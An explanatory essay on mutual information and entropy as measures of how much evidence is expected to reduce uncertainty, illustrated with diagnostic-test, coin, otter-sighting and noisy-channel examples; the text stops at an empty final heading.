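# Mutual information as a measure of the value of evidence

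## Uncertainty about a hypothesis and how entropy measures it

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much we should expect an observation to reduce our uncertainty about a question. It can help a doctor decide whether to order a blood test, or a scientist choose between two experiments. For a question T and an observation E, it is I(T;E) = H(T) − H(T|E), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before the observation and H(T|E) is the uncertainty we should expect to remain afterwards.

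The engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon published the mathematics in 1948 as a theory of telegraph and telephone signals. According to Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, Good and Card were probably the first to use it for medical diagnosis, in 1971. Psychologists call the same quantity expected information gain and use it to model how people search for evidence. Crupi, Nelson and colleagues review this work in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*. Both terms on the right of the formula are amounts of uncertainty, so the formula is meaningless without a way to measure uncertainty.

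### Targets, results and Bayes' rule

A target is a question together with a list of its possible answers, called hypotheses. Exactly one hypothesis must be true, so the list has to be exclusive (no two are true together) and exhaustive (no possibility is missing). Crupi and colleagues use the example of an infection that any of three viruses might have caused. If a patient could carry two of the viruses at once, the list needs an entry for that. Each hypothesis has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The smallest useful target is a yes/no question, with one hypothesis and its negation.

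Evidence changes these probabilities, as a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the probability that a person picked at random from this population died is 0.0087. This is the prior, the probability before any evidence comes in. Of the 16.6 million people who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so learning that the person was in this age group raises the probability to 0.082, which is the posterior.

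Bayes' rule reaches the same figure from the other direction:

P(t|e) = P(t) × P(e|t) / P(e)

Here t is a hypothesis, e is what one has learned, and the upright bar means "given". Among those who died, 57% were 75 or older, against 6% of the whole population. Old age is a little over nine times as common among the dead as in the whole population, so the rule multiplies the prior by that factor. The rule is useful because P(e|t) is often easier to find than P(t|e). For example, a laboratory can measure how often a test is positive in people who have a disease, and two doctors can agree on that figure even if they disagree about how likely a particular patient is to have the disease. Moving from prior to posterior in this way assumes that e is everything one has newly learned, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* includes in its statement of the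 principle.

"The person was 75 or older" is a result, while the evidence variable is the person's age group, which has two possible values. The other value would also have changed the probability: among people under 75, about 1.04 million of 258 million died, which gives a posterior of 0.004. An evidence variable therefore has one posterior for each possible result, along with the probability of that result. Mutual information is a property of the evidence variable, so you can calculate it before making the observation.

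### From surprise to entropy

To measure uncertainty, Benish begins with the surprise that a single event would cause. He requires that a less likely event be more surprising, and that the surprise at two independent events occurring together be the sum of their separate surprises. Two events are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so heads on a fair coin and a six on a fair die have a joint probability of 1/12. The surprise at an event with probability 1/12 must therefore equal the surprise at an event with probability 1/2 plus the surprise at an event with probability 1/6.

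The second condition requires a function that turns multiplication into addition, as a logarithm does. Some natural-looking candidates fail this test. For example, if the surprise at an event of probability p were 1 − p, one head from a fair coin would score 1/2, so two heads in a row should score 1, but the formula gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The function −log₂ p is the only measure of surprise that adds across independent events, never rises as probability rises, and equals 1 at probability 1/2. Call the measure f. Two heads in two fair coin tosses have probability 1/4, so f(1/4) = 2, and a run of k heads has surprise k. An event of probability 1/√2 has surprise 1/2, because two independent occurrences of it have probability 1/2 and therefore a total surprise of 1. The same reasoning gives f((1/2)^x) = x for every positive fraction x. These probabilities lie arbitrarily close together and f never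 rises as probability rises, so the formula must also hold for the values of x in between. Since p = (1/2)^x when x = −log₂ p, it follows that f(p) = −log₂ p.

The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p. *Novelty or Surprise?* traces the term to Tribus. The unit of surprisal is the bit, a contraction of "binary digit" that *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) credits to J. W. Tukey. Using another base for the logarithm only changes the unit; a decimal digit is about 3.3 bits. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10 bits, a one-in-a-million event has about 20, and an event of probability zero has infinite surprisal.

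Somebody who does not yet know which hypothesis is true cannot know how surprising the truth will be, but can work out the average. That average is the entropy of the target:

H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. Benish's example is a patient whose condition has four possible causes, d1 to d4.

| Disease | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal | Questions needed |
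|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 3 |
| d2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| d3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 3 |
| d4 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.75 bits. If all four diseases were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four hypotheses. Shannon proved that the maximum for n hypotheses is log₂ n, that only equal probabilities reach it, and that any shift towards equality raises the entropy. Entropy is zero only when one hypothesis has probability 1.

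The last column of the table can be read as the number of yes/no questions needed to diagnose the patient, if every answer is truthful. The best first question is whether the patient has d2, because the chances are even. If the answer is no, the next question is about d4, which again splits the remaining probability in half, and the third, if necessary, is about d1. One question is enough half the time, two are needed a quarter of the time, and three are needed in the remaining quarter. The average is 1.75 questions, the same as the entropy.

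The match is exact here because every probability is a power of one half. For other probabilities, an even split may not exist, and the average number of questions is then slightly higher than the entropy. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) state in *Twenty (simple) questions* that, in general, the best strategy needs on average at least H questions and fewer than H + 1. Three equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but the best strategy needs 1.67 questions on average.

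### The entropy of a yes/no hypothesis

The entropy of a hypothesis and its negation depends only on the hypothesis's probability p. It rises from zero at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = 0.5, then falls symmetrically to zero at p = 1. Hypotheses with probabilities of 10% and 90% each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because being 90% sure that a hypothesis is false is the same as being 90% sure that its negation is true.

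The entropy curve is very steep near probabilities of 0 and 1 and almost flat around 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the entropy by less than 0.03 bits, while moving from 0 to 0.01 raises it by 0.081 bits. The entropy at 0.01 is small, even though the hypothesis would be very surprising if true, because entropy averages the surprisal over both outcomes. If the hypothesis is true, the surprisal is 6.6 bits, but this happens only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the surprisal is about 0.014 bits.

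The question-counting interpretation seems to break down for a single case, because nobody can ask 0.081 of a question, but it works when many cases are settled together. Suppose 100 patients each have an independent 1% chance of a disease. Surprisals of independent events add, so the joint entropy is about 8.1 bits. The bound in Dagan and colleagues implies that the best strategy identifies every sick patient with an average of between 8.1 and 9.1 questions for the whole group, provided that a question can cover several patients at once, such as "is anyone in this half ill?" Asking about each patient in turn would take 100 questions.

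### Shannon's requirements

Shannon derived the same formula from three properties he thought any measure of uncertainty should have, without assuming a connection to surprise. The measure should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities makes only a tiny change in the uncertainty. When all the possibilities are equally likely, it should increase with their number. When a choice is made in two stages, the total uncertainty should equal that of the first stage plus that of the second multiplied by the probability that the second stage occurs.

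Benish applies this last property to his four diseases. The first stage determines whether the patient has d1, with probabilities 1/8 and 7/8. If the patient does not, the second stage determines which of the other three diseases it is, with probabilities 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The first stage has an entropy of 0.544 bits. The second has an entropy of 1.379 bits but is needed only 7/8 of the time, so it contributes 1.206 bits, and the total is again 1.75 bits.

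Shannon proved that the only measures with all three properties have the form −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof starts with equally likely options. A choice among eight can be made as three successive choices between two, so it must have three times the uncertainty of one such choice, and similar arguments show that the measure for n options must be proportional to log n. The proof then handles unequal probabilities by grouping equally likely options. Suppose a bag holds three red balls, two white and one black, and one is drawn at random. The uncertainty about which ball is drawn is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, and it must be the same in total if we learn the colour first and then the particular ball. Once the colour is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 bits if the ball is red, 1 bit if it is white and 0 if it is black, which averages 1.126 bits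 over the six balls. The uncertainty about the colour must therefore be the other 1.459 bits, which is what the entropy formula gives for probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same counting works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical monograph, proves a version of a theorem by Faddeev in which the staging requirement, called the chain rule, needs only continuity added to it to determine entropy up to a constant factor. Anyone who prefers another measure of uncertainty therefore has to give up the chain rule in this form, which they can coherently do. Crupi and colleagues point out that several rival measures also follow uniquely from axioms of their own. The case for Shannon's measure is that it fits the counting of questions, since a second question that comes up only half the time adds half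 a question on average. Shannon called his own version of the theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and expected the real justification of his definitions to come from what they could be used to prove.

### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what they mean or how much they matter. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside because an engineer has to build a line that can carry whichever message someone chooses to send. The omission is more noticeable in other settings. Benish gives the example of a patient with a 50-50 chance of survival. The news that the patient has died contains one bit, the same as the news that a fair coin has come up heads.

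The distance between the hypotheses does not affect entropy. Someone who gives equal probability to two heights for a tower has one bit of uncertainty whether the heights are 100 and 101 metres or 100 and 300 metres, though most people would say that person is much further from knowing the height in the second case. Swapping the probabilities of two diseases also leaves the entropy unchanged, even if one is a passing infection and the other a cancer.

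Entropy depends on how the hypotheses are listed, which is a choice. Suppose that d2 in Benish's example comes in two equally common strains, and a doctor lists them separately. By the chain rule, this adds half a bit and raises the entropy from 1.75 to 2.25 bits, even though the patient is no different and the doctor has learned nothing. If one drug cures both strains, the extra half bit is uncertainty the doctor doesn't need to resolve.

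## Mutual information as expected reduction in uncertainty

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection, and a doctor can order a test that comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. The doctor starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the patient is infected. The mutual information between infection status and the test result is the average amount by which the result reduces that uncertainty.

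Among 100 such patients, we expect 50 to have the infection, of whom 45 test positive and 5 test negative. Of the 50 uninfected patients, we expect 10 to test positive and 40 to test negative. Since 45 of the 55 positive results come from infected patients, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 45/55, or 0.818. A negative result lowers it to 5/45, or 0.111.

### The average over results

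Each result would leave the doctor with a different amount of uncertainty. For a result e, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy formula with posteriors in place of priors:

H(T|e) = −Σ P(t|e) log₂ P(t|e)

This comes to 0.684 bits after a positive result and 0.503 bits after a negative one. The doctor can't know in advance which result will come, but does know that a positive result has a probability of 0.55 and a negative one 0.45. The conditional entropy H(T|E) is the average of the remaining uncertainties, using these probabilities as weights:

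H(T|E) = Σ P(e) H(T|e) = 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.603 bits

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before the test and this average:

I(T;E) = H(T) − H(T|E) = 1 − 0.603 = 0.397 bits

The calculation is the same with more hypotheses and more results. In Benish's example, the four possible diseases have an entropy of 1.75 bits. A hypothetical test with three possible results has 0.345 bits of mutual information with the disease, so a doctor should expect 1.405 bits of uncertainty to remain after the test.

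The doctor needs only the prior and the test's error rates for these calculations, so she can evaluate the test before taking any blood. After the test, her uncertainty will be either 0.684 or 0.503 bits, not the expected value of 0.603. With a different prior, one of the results could leave her more uncertain than before. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of methods for choosing experiments, stresses that observation reduces entropy on average but not necessarily for each result.

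The doctor's figure for mutual information is reliable only if the assumed error rates are right. If the test were really positive for 40% of uninfected people, its mutual information with the infection would be 0.214 bits, about half of what the doctor calculated. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) explain that the measure is so sensitive to a wrong model because the assumed error rates determine both the posteriors and the probabilities used to average over the results. In this case, the doctor would think the probability of infection after a positive result is 0.818 when it is really 0.692, and would also underestimate how often positive results occur.

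### The joint form

The difference between the two entropies can also be written as a single sum over all pairs of a hypothesis and a result. The derivation takes four steps.

First, write H(T) as a sum over pairs. The probability of a hypothesis is the total of its joint probabilities with each result: the 50% of patients who have the infection consist of 45% who have it and test positive, and 5% who have it and test negative. Therefore

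H(T) = −Σ P(t,e) log₂ P(t)

with the sum now running over all pairs. Second, put the formula for H(T|e) into the average that defines H(T|E). Each term log₂ P(t|e) then has the weight P(e) × P(t|e), which is the joint probability P(t,e):

H(T|E) = −Σ P(t,e) log₂ P(t|e)

Third, subtract. The two sums have the same weights, and the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so

I(T;E) = Σ P(t,e) log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)]

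Fourth, replace P(t|e) with P(t,e)/P(e), which is the definition of a conditional probability:

I(T;E) = Σ P(t,e) log₂ [P(t,e) / (P(t)P(e))]

The product P(t)P(e) is the probability that the pair would have if the hypothesis and the result were independent. Mutual information is therefore the average, on a logarithmic scale, of how far the true joint probabilities depart from independence. A pair with a joint probability of zero contributes nothing to the sum. For the infection test, the four pairs are:

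| Pair | Joint probability | Probability if independent | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.710 | 0.3197 |
| Infected, negative | 0.05 | 0.225 | −2.170 | −0.1085 |
| Uninfected, positive | 0.10 | 0.275 | −1.459 | −0.1459 |
| Uninfected, negative | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.830 | 0.3320 |

The contributions add up to 0.397 bits, as before. The two rows with negative contributions are the test's errors, which happen less often than they would if the result were independent of the infection.

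### Symmetry

Swapping T and E in the joint form doesn't change its value, so I(T;E) = I(E;T). We can therefore also calculate mutual information as H(E) − H(E|T), the expected reduction in uncertainty about the result from learning which hypothesis is true. In the example, positive and negative results have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the result has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Knowing that the patient is infected leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the result, and knowing that the patient is uninfected leaves 0.722 bits. The average is 0.595 bits, and 0.993 − 0.595 is again 0.397, allowing for rounding.

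The test result is therefore exactly as informative about the infection as the infection is about the test result. The conditional probabilities still differ. An infected person has a 0.9 chance of testing positive, while a person who tests positive has a 0.818 chance of being infected. The two reductions can also be different proportions of the initial uncertainty. The identity of a card drawn at random from a pack of 52 has an entropy of 5.7 bits, and its colour has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning the colour removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the card, less than a fifth of the total, while learning the card removes the entire 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour.

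Because mutual information is symmetric, it also can't show which variable causes the other. An infection causes a positive test and not the reverse, but the mutual information is the same in both directions.

Abdulsamad and colleagues call the two readings of mutual information inferential and predictive. The inferential reading measures how much the data should change our beliefs about the hypotheses, and the predictive reading measures how much the hypotheses explain the variation in the data. The two quantities are equal for Shannon's measure but not for every generalisation of it. For example, the version they derive for experimenters who distrust their own model isn't symmetric.

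The predictive form is often much easier to calculate. The inferential form requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the set of hypotheses may be infinite. The predictive form requires only the current probabilities of the hypotheses, and its entropies are over the possible answers, of which there are only two if the question is yes/no. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the predictive form to choose which examples a machine-learning system should learn from next when each answer is expensive to obtain.

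The predictive form also makes it clearer what a good question looks like. According to Houlsby and colleagues, its answer is uncertain overall, but each hypothesis predicts an answer confidently, so the hypotheses disagree. Uncertainty about the answer isn't enough. Suppose a second test for the infection came back positive half the time for infected and uninfected people alike. Its result would have an entropy of 1 bit, slightly more than the first test's 0.993, but all of that uncertainty would remain after we learned whether the patient was infected, so the test would have no mutual information with the infection.

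Houlsby and colleagues criticise an older method, maximum entropy sampling, for ranking questions by H(E) alone. This works if the answers to all the questions are equally noisy, because H(E|T) is then the same for each. When the noise varies, the method can keep choosing questions whose answers are mostly noise.

### Why the posteriors average back to the prior

If we average the posteriors of a hypothesis over the possible results, using the probabilities of the results as weights, we always get the prior back:

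Σ P(e) P(t|e) = Σ P(t,e) = P(t)

For the infection test, the expected probability of infection after the result is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.111 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the test. The doctor can expect the probability to change, but not to rise or fall on average. A doctor who expects it to rise on average should raise it before testing.

The expected posterior is always equal to the prior, but this rule is easy to get wrong. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, gave readers a prior over the unknown success rate of a process and asked for their expected posterior after two more observations. Most of the blogger's fellow Bayesians, statisticians who assign probabilities to hypotheses, got it wrong. A typical answer was a distribution somewhat narrower than the prior. Two successes, two failures and one of each have probabilities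 of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the three resulting posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, average to exactly the prior. With 100 more observations, every possible posterior would be much narrower than the prior, but their weighted average would still equal it.

This raises a puzzle that *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If you should expect to give each hypothesis the same probability after an observation as you do now, why make the observation?

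Uncertainty can fall on average even though probabilities do not change on average, because the entropy curve for a yes/no hypothesis bulges upwards. A straight line joining the points on the curve at the two posteriors, 0.111 and 0.818, has a height of 0.603 bits at the prior of 0.5. This is the average remaining entropy. The curve has a height of 1 bit at the same prior, and the difference, 0.397 bits, is the mutual information. Because the curve bulges upwards everywhere, the line can't pass above it.

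*The Principle of Predicted Improvement* gives another answer, which uses only probabilities. The probability of infection is different from the probability of whichever hypothesis is true. If the patient is infected, a positive result has a probability of 0.9, so the probability of infection should move to 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.111 = 0.747 on average. If the patient is uninfected, it should move to 0.253 on average. The doctor considers the two cases equally likely, so the expected probability of infection stays at 0.5. In both cases, however, the probability of the true hypothesis rises from 0.5 to an expected 0.747. The post proves that the expected probability of the true hypothesis rises for every observation that isn't independent of the question.

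### When the evidence is an event that may not happen

Evidence such as a fingerprint or a sighting is a variable with two values, "it occurs" and "it does not", and its absence also changes the probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose that there is a 50% chance that otters live along a river. A walker who goes there once has a 10% chance of seeing an otter if they do, and no chance if they don't. A sighting would show that otters live there, but it has a probability of only 0.05. If the walker sees nothing, which has a probability of 0.95, the probability of otters falls slightly, to about 0.474. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the original 0.5 (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.474 ≈ 0.5).

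The mutual information between the walk and the presence of otters is only 0.052 bits, even though a sighting would remove a whole bit of uncertainty, because it is an average over the walk's possible outcomes and most walks end without a sighting. If the walker goes 20 times, and the chance of a sighting is independent each time, the mutual information rises to 0.72 bits. Seeing no otters on any of the 20 walks would be substantial evidence of their absence, lowering the probability that they are present to 0.11.

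The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a historical example of people ignoring the rule that posteriors must average to the prior. In 1631, the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If the accused woman was afraid in prison, they took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, they took that as proof too, because witches were supposed to put on a bold front. But the two posteriors can't both be higher than the prior. If fear is evidence of guilt, then calmness must be evidence of innocence. If neither is evidence, then the mutual information between her guilt and her behaviour was zero, and the accusers learned nothing about her guilt from watching her.

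### From noisy lines to experiments

Shannon needed the measure to work out how much information gets through a line that garbles some of the symbols. He considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise that changes 1% of them. The line transmits fewer than 990 bits a second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon shows why subtracting the errors fails with an extreme case, in which the noise is so bad that the received digits have nothing to do with the original ones. Half of them would still match by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

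Shannon instead subtracts the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message, which he calls the equivocation. This is the conditional entropy H(T|E), where the target T is the message and the evidence E is the received signal. Each received digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit, or 81 bits a second. The line therefore transmits 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. Shannon called this quantity the rate of transmission, and Robert Fano later named it "mutual information".

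He also proved a theorem that gives the equivocation a practical meaning. Suppose an observer sees both the original message and the received one, and sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. The smallest capacity that lets this line correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors is 81 bits a second. Conditional entropy is thus the amount of information the receiver still lacks.

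Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure to scientific experiments. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) describes the analogy with communication, in which the unknown quantity of interest is the source of the signal and the data are the output of a noisy line. Lindley wanted to choose between experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

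Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, contrast Lindley's measure with another approach from the same period, in which a typical problem was whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting a few of them. In that approach, the value of the inspection depends on what a wrong decision would cost. Lindley's measure doesn't require these costs, which is an advantage when nobody knows them. In disease surveillance, for example, Manathunga and colleagues point out that people don't always know in advance how the information will improve health. They choose the cheapest sample that is likely to make the estimate precise enough, rather than maximising mutual information.

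Lindley's measure needs a prior, and some statisticians object to giving hypotheses probabilities. Lindley thought that a theory of the information in an experiment would probably have to be Bayesian. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* was an attempt to build a non-Bayesian one.

For some pairs of experiments, the prior doesn't affect which has more mutual information, and Lindley compared several such pairs. For example, a test that detects 90% of infections and has a 20% false-positive rate has more mutual information with the infection than one with the same detection rate and a 40% false-positive rate, unless the doctor is already certain whether the patient is infected. For other pairs, the ranking depends on the prior. Suppose one test detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive, while another detects every infection but is also positive for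 half of uninfected people. If 10% of patients have the infection, the first test has 0.186 bits of mutual information with it and the second has 0.093. If 90% have it, the figures are reversed. Someone who refuses to assign a probability to the infection can't use mutual information to choose between these two tests.

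## What zero and the maximum mean

Mutual information ranges from zero to H(T), the uncertainty about the target before the observation. It is zero when no possible result would change the probability of any hypothesis, and it equals H(T) when every possible result would show which hypothesis is true. The infection test provides 0.397 bits out of a possible 1.

### Why mutual information is never negative

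For a yes/no hypothesis, mutual information can't be negative because the entropy curve bulges upwards. The proof for any number of hypotheses uses a similar fact about logarithms, which follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of several numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. For example, the base-2 logarithms of 2 and 8 are 1 and 3, which average 2, while the logarithm of 5, the average of 2 and 8, is 2.32.

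Tse (2017), in *Lecture 3*, of a Stanford course on information theory, uses the inequality to prove that mutual information is never negative. For every pair of a hypothesis and a result that can occur together, take the probability the pair would have if the two were independent, and divide it by the actual probability. This is the ratio from the joint form turned upside down, so its average logarithm is minus the mutual information:

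−I(T;E) = Σ P(t,e) log₂ [P(t)P(e) / P(t,e)] ≤ log₂ Σ P(t,e) × [P(t)P(e) / P(t,e)] = log₂ Σ P(t)P(e) ≤ log₂ 1 = 0

The first "≤" is Jensen's inequality. P(t,e) then cancels, leaving a sum of P(t)P(e). This sum is 1 over all pairs, so it is at most 1 over the pairs that can occur. For the infection test, the four ratios are 0.61, 4.5, 2.75 and 0.56. Weighted by how often each pair occurs, the ratios average exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Their logarithms, weighted the same way, average −0.397.

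Shannon reached the same conclusion by comparing entropies. The uncertainty about two things together is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties. The infection and the test result have separate entropies of 1 and 0.993 bits, and their joint entropy is 1.595 bits. The mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, again 0.397 bits.

The inequality applies only to the average over results. A single test result can leave a doctor more uncertain, but if she expects the test to do so on average, she has miscalculated.

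### When mutual information is zero

Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only when all the ratios are equal. For the mutual information to be zero, P(t)P(e) must also sum to 1 over the pairs that occur, which makes every ratio 1 and P(t)P(e) zero for pairs that never occur. Then P(t,e) = P(t)P(e) for every pair, so T and E are independent. Conversely, if T and E are independent, every logarithm in the sum is zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gets this condition in one step by applying Jensen's inequality to x log x, whose graph has no straight sections.

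Dividing P(t,e) = P(t)P(e) by P(e) gives P(t|e) = P(t), so every possible result would leave every hypothesis as probable as before. Dividing by P(t) instead gives P(e|t) = P(e), so each result has the same probability under every hypothesis that might be true. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) calls an experiment "totally non-informative" if its results have the same probabilities under every hypothesis, and uses it as the baseline for measuring the information in other experiments.

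The effects of different results can't cancel out to make the mutual information zero. Suppose a test is equally likely to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 or lower it to 0.4. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is 0.029 bits.

Independence is stricter than zero correlation. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be too cold, at the right temperature or too hot, and an alarm sounds unless the temperature is right. If we code the three temperatures as −1, 0 and 1, their correlation with the alarm is zero, because the alarm is just as common at one extreme as at the other. Their mutual information is 0.918 bits, out of a possible 1.585. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that mutual information, unlike correlation, doesn't require numerical variables.

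### What zero does not mean

Evidence that gives no information about one target may give a lot about another. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and you learn whether the number is 1 or 2. The chance that the number is even is one half either way, so the answer has zero mutual information with whether the number is even. Its mutual information with the number itself is 0.918 bits.

Whether mutual information is zero also depends on the probabilities. Suppose instead that the die is loaded, so that a six has a probability of 0.5 and each other number a probability of 0.1. The number is then even with probability 0.5 if it is 1 or 2, and with probability 0.75 otherwise. Learning whether the number is 1 or 2 now gives 0.032 bits of information about whether it is even.

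Two variables can have zero mutual information and still be causally connected. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one always changes whether the light is on. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, you learn nothing about the light from looking at one switch, although you could work out whether it is on by looking at both.

A very small value differs from zero because many weakly informative observations can add up. Suppose that a test comes back positive for 50% of infected people and 49% of uninfected people. If the prior probability of infection is 0.5, one test has only 0.00007 bits of mutual information with infection status. But 10,000 tests of the same patient, with independent errors, would remove nearly half of the uncertainty. If the test were positive for exactly 50% of both groups, no number of repetitions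 would help.

### The upper limits

Mutual information is H(T) − H(T|E). H(T|E) is an average of entropies, none of which can be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(T). It equals H(T) only if every possible result settles the question, leaving zero entropy.

Mutual information reaches its maximum only when every possible result is conclusive. For example, a test might detect half of all infections and never give a false positive. A positive result then proves infection, but if the prior probability of infection is 0.5, a negative result still leaves a one-in-three chance of it. On average, the test removes 0.311 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

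Mutual information reaches its maximum when no result is possible under two different hypotheses, which is how Ginebra defines a "totally informative" experiment. Several results can point to the same hypothesis without reducing the mutual information, as when the identity of a playing card determines its colour.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(T;E) also equals H(E) − H(E|T). It therefore can't exceed H(E), the uncertainty about which result will occur. An observation with n possible results has at most log₂ n bits of entropy, so it can't provide more than log₂ n bits of information about anything. For a yes/no answer, the limit is 1 bit.

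We can sometimes use these limits to show that a test can't settle a question, even if we know nothing about its accuracy. Benish's four diseases have an entropy of 1.75 bits, but a test with three possible results can provide at most 1.585 bits, so no such test can always identify the disease.

The limit is lower still when the results are not equally likely. Suppose that one of nine identical-looking coins is heavier than the rest. The identity of the heavy coin has 3.17 bits of entropy, and one weighing on a balance scale has three possible results: left heavier, right heavier and balanced. If you weigh three coins against three, the results are equally likely and the weighing gives you 1.585 bits, half of what you need. You can then find the heavy coin by taking the three that could still be heavy and weighing one against another. If you start by weighing four against four, the scale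 will balance only one time in nine, and the expected information is 1.39 bits.

An observation whose result is nearly certain in advance therefore has little mutual information with anything. The walk along the river had a 5% chance of an otter sighting, so the entropy of its result is 0.286 bits, and it could not have provided more information than that about any question.

### The share of uncertainty removed

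Dividing mutual information by H(T) gives the share of the initial uncertainty that we expect the evidence to remove. Statisticians call it the uncertainty coefficient. It is 0 when the evidence is independent of T and 1 when the evidence always determines T, and it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm.

Benish analyzes data on 1,057 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. Of these, 190 had one, so the uncertainty about a random patient's diagnosis is initially 0.680 bits. A blood test for a protein that clots release has 0.125 bits of mutual information with the diagnosis, which is 18% of that uncertainty. A risk score based on the patient's history and a physical examination has 0.111 bits, or 16%. With both results, 71% of the uncertainty remains on average.

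The share depends on the prior as well as the test. Suppose the doctor uses the infection test, which is positive for 90% of infected and 20% of uninfected people, to screen a population in which 1% are infected. Among 10,000 people, we expect 100 to be infected, of whom 90 test positive. We also expect 1,980 false positives among the other 9,900. A positive result raises the probability of infection to only 4.3%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.13%.

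The doctor starts with 0.0808 bits of uncertainty about each person. A positive result, which has a probability of 0.207, leaves 0.258 bits, more than she started with, and a negative result leaves 0.014. On average, 0.0645 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.0163 bits, or 20% of the initial uncertainty. This is about 24 times less information than at a prior of 0.5, because there is 12 times less uncertainty to remove and the test removes half as large a share.

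| Prior probability of infection | H(T) (bits) | I(T;E) (bits) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0017 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.016 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.397 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.019 | 24% |

The table isn't symmetric around 0.5 because the test's false positive and false negative rates differ. The share of uncertainty a test removes is different from the amount of information it provides. A perfect test would remove 100% of the uncertainty at a prior of 0.01, but that is only 0.081 bits, about a fifth of what the imperfect test removes at a prior of 0.5.

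Two doctors with different priors will therefore assign the same test different amounts of information, and both may be right. We can describe the test itself by the largest mutual information it could have at any prior. Benish calls this its channel capacity, a term from communication theory. The infection test has a capacity of 0.398 bits, which it reaches at a prior of about 0.52.

### Targets with no maximum

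The height of a tower could be any of infinitely many numbers. Identifying it exactly would take infinitely many digits, so its entropy is infinite and sets no upper limit on the mutual information.

Suppose a surveyor's uncertainty about a height follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and her instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the formula I = ½ log₂(1 + v) for the mutual information, where v is the variance (squared standard deviation) of the height divided by the variance of the error. Here the mutual information is 3.3 bits. It rises to 6.6 bits if the standard deviation of the error is 10 centimetres, and to 10 bits if it is 1 centimetre. Each tenfold reduction in the error's standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits, so the mutual information has no maximum.

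The limit H(E) still applies if the results are discrete. An instrument that can display only 256 different readings can't provide more than 8 bits about the height, however accurate it is.

The share of uncertainty removed makes sense here only if the surveyor first rounds the height, for example to the nearest metre, so that its entropy is finite. The share then depends on how coarsely she rounds.

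### People who are already certain

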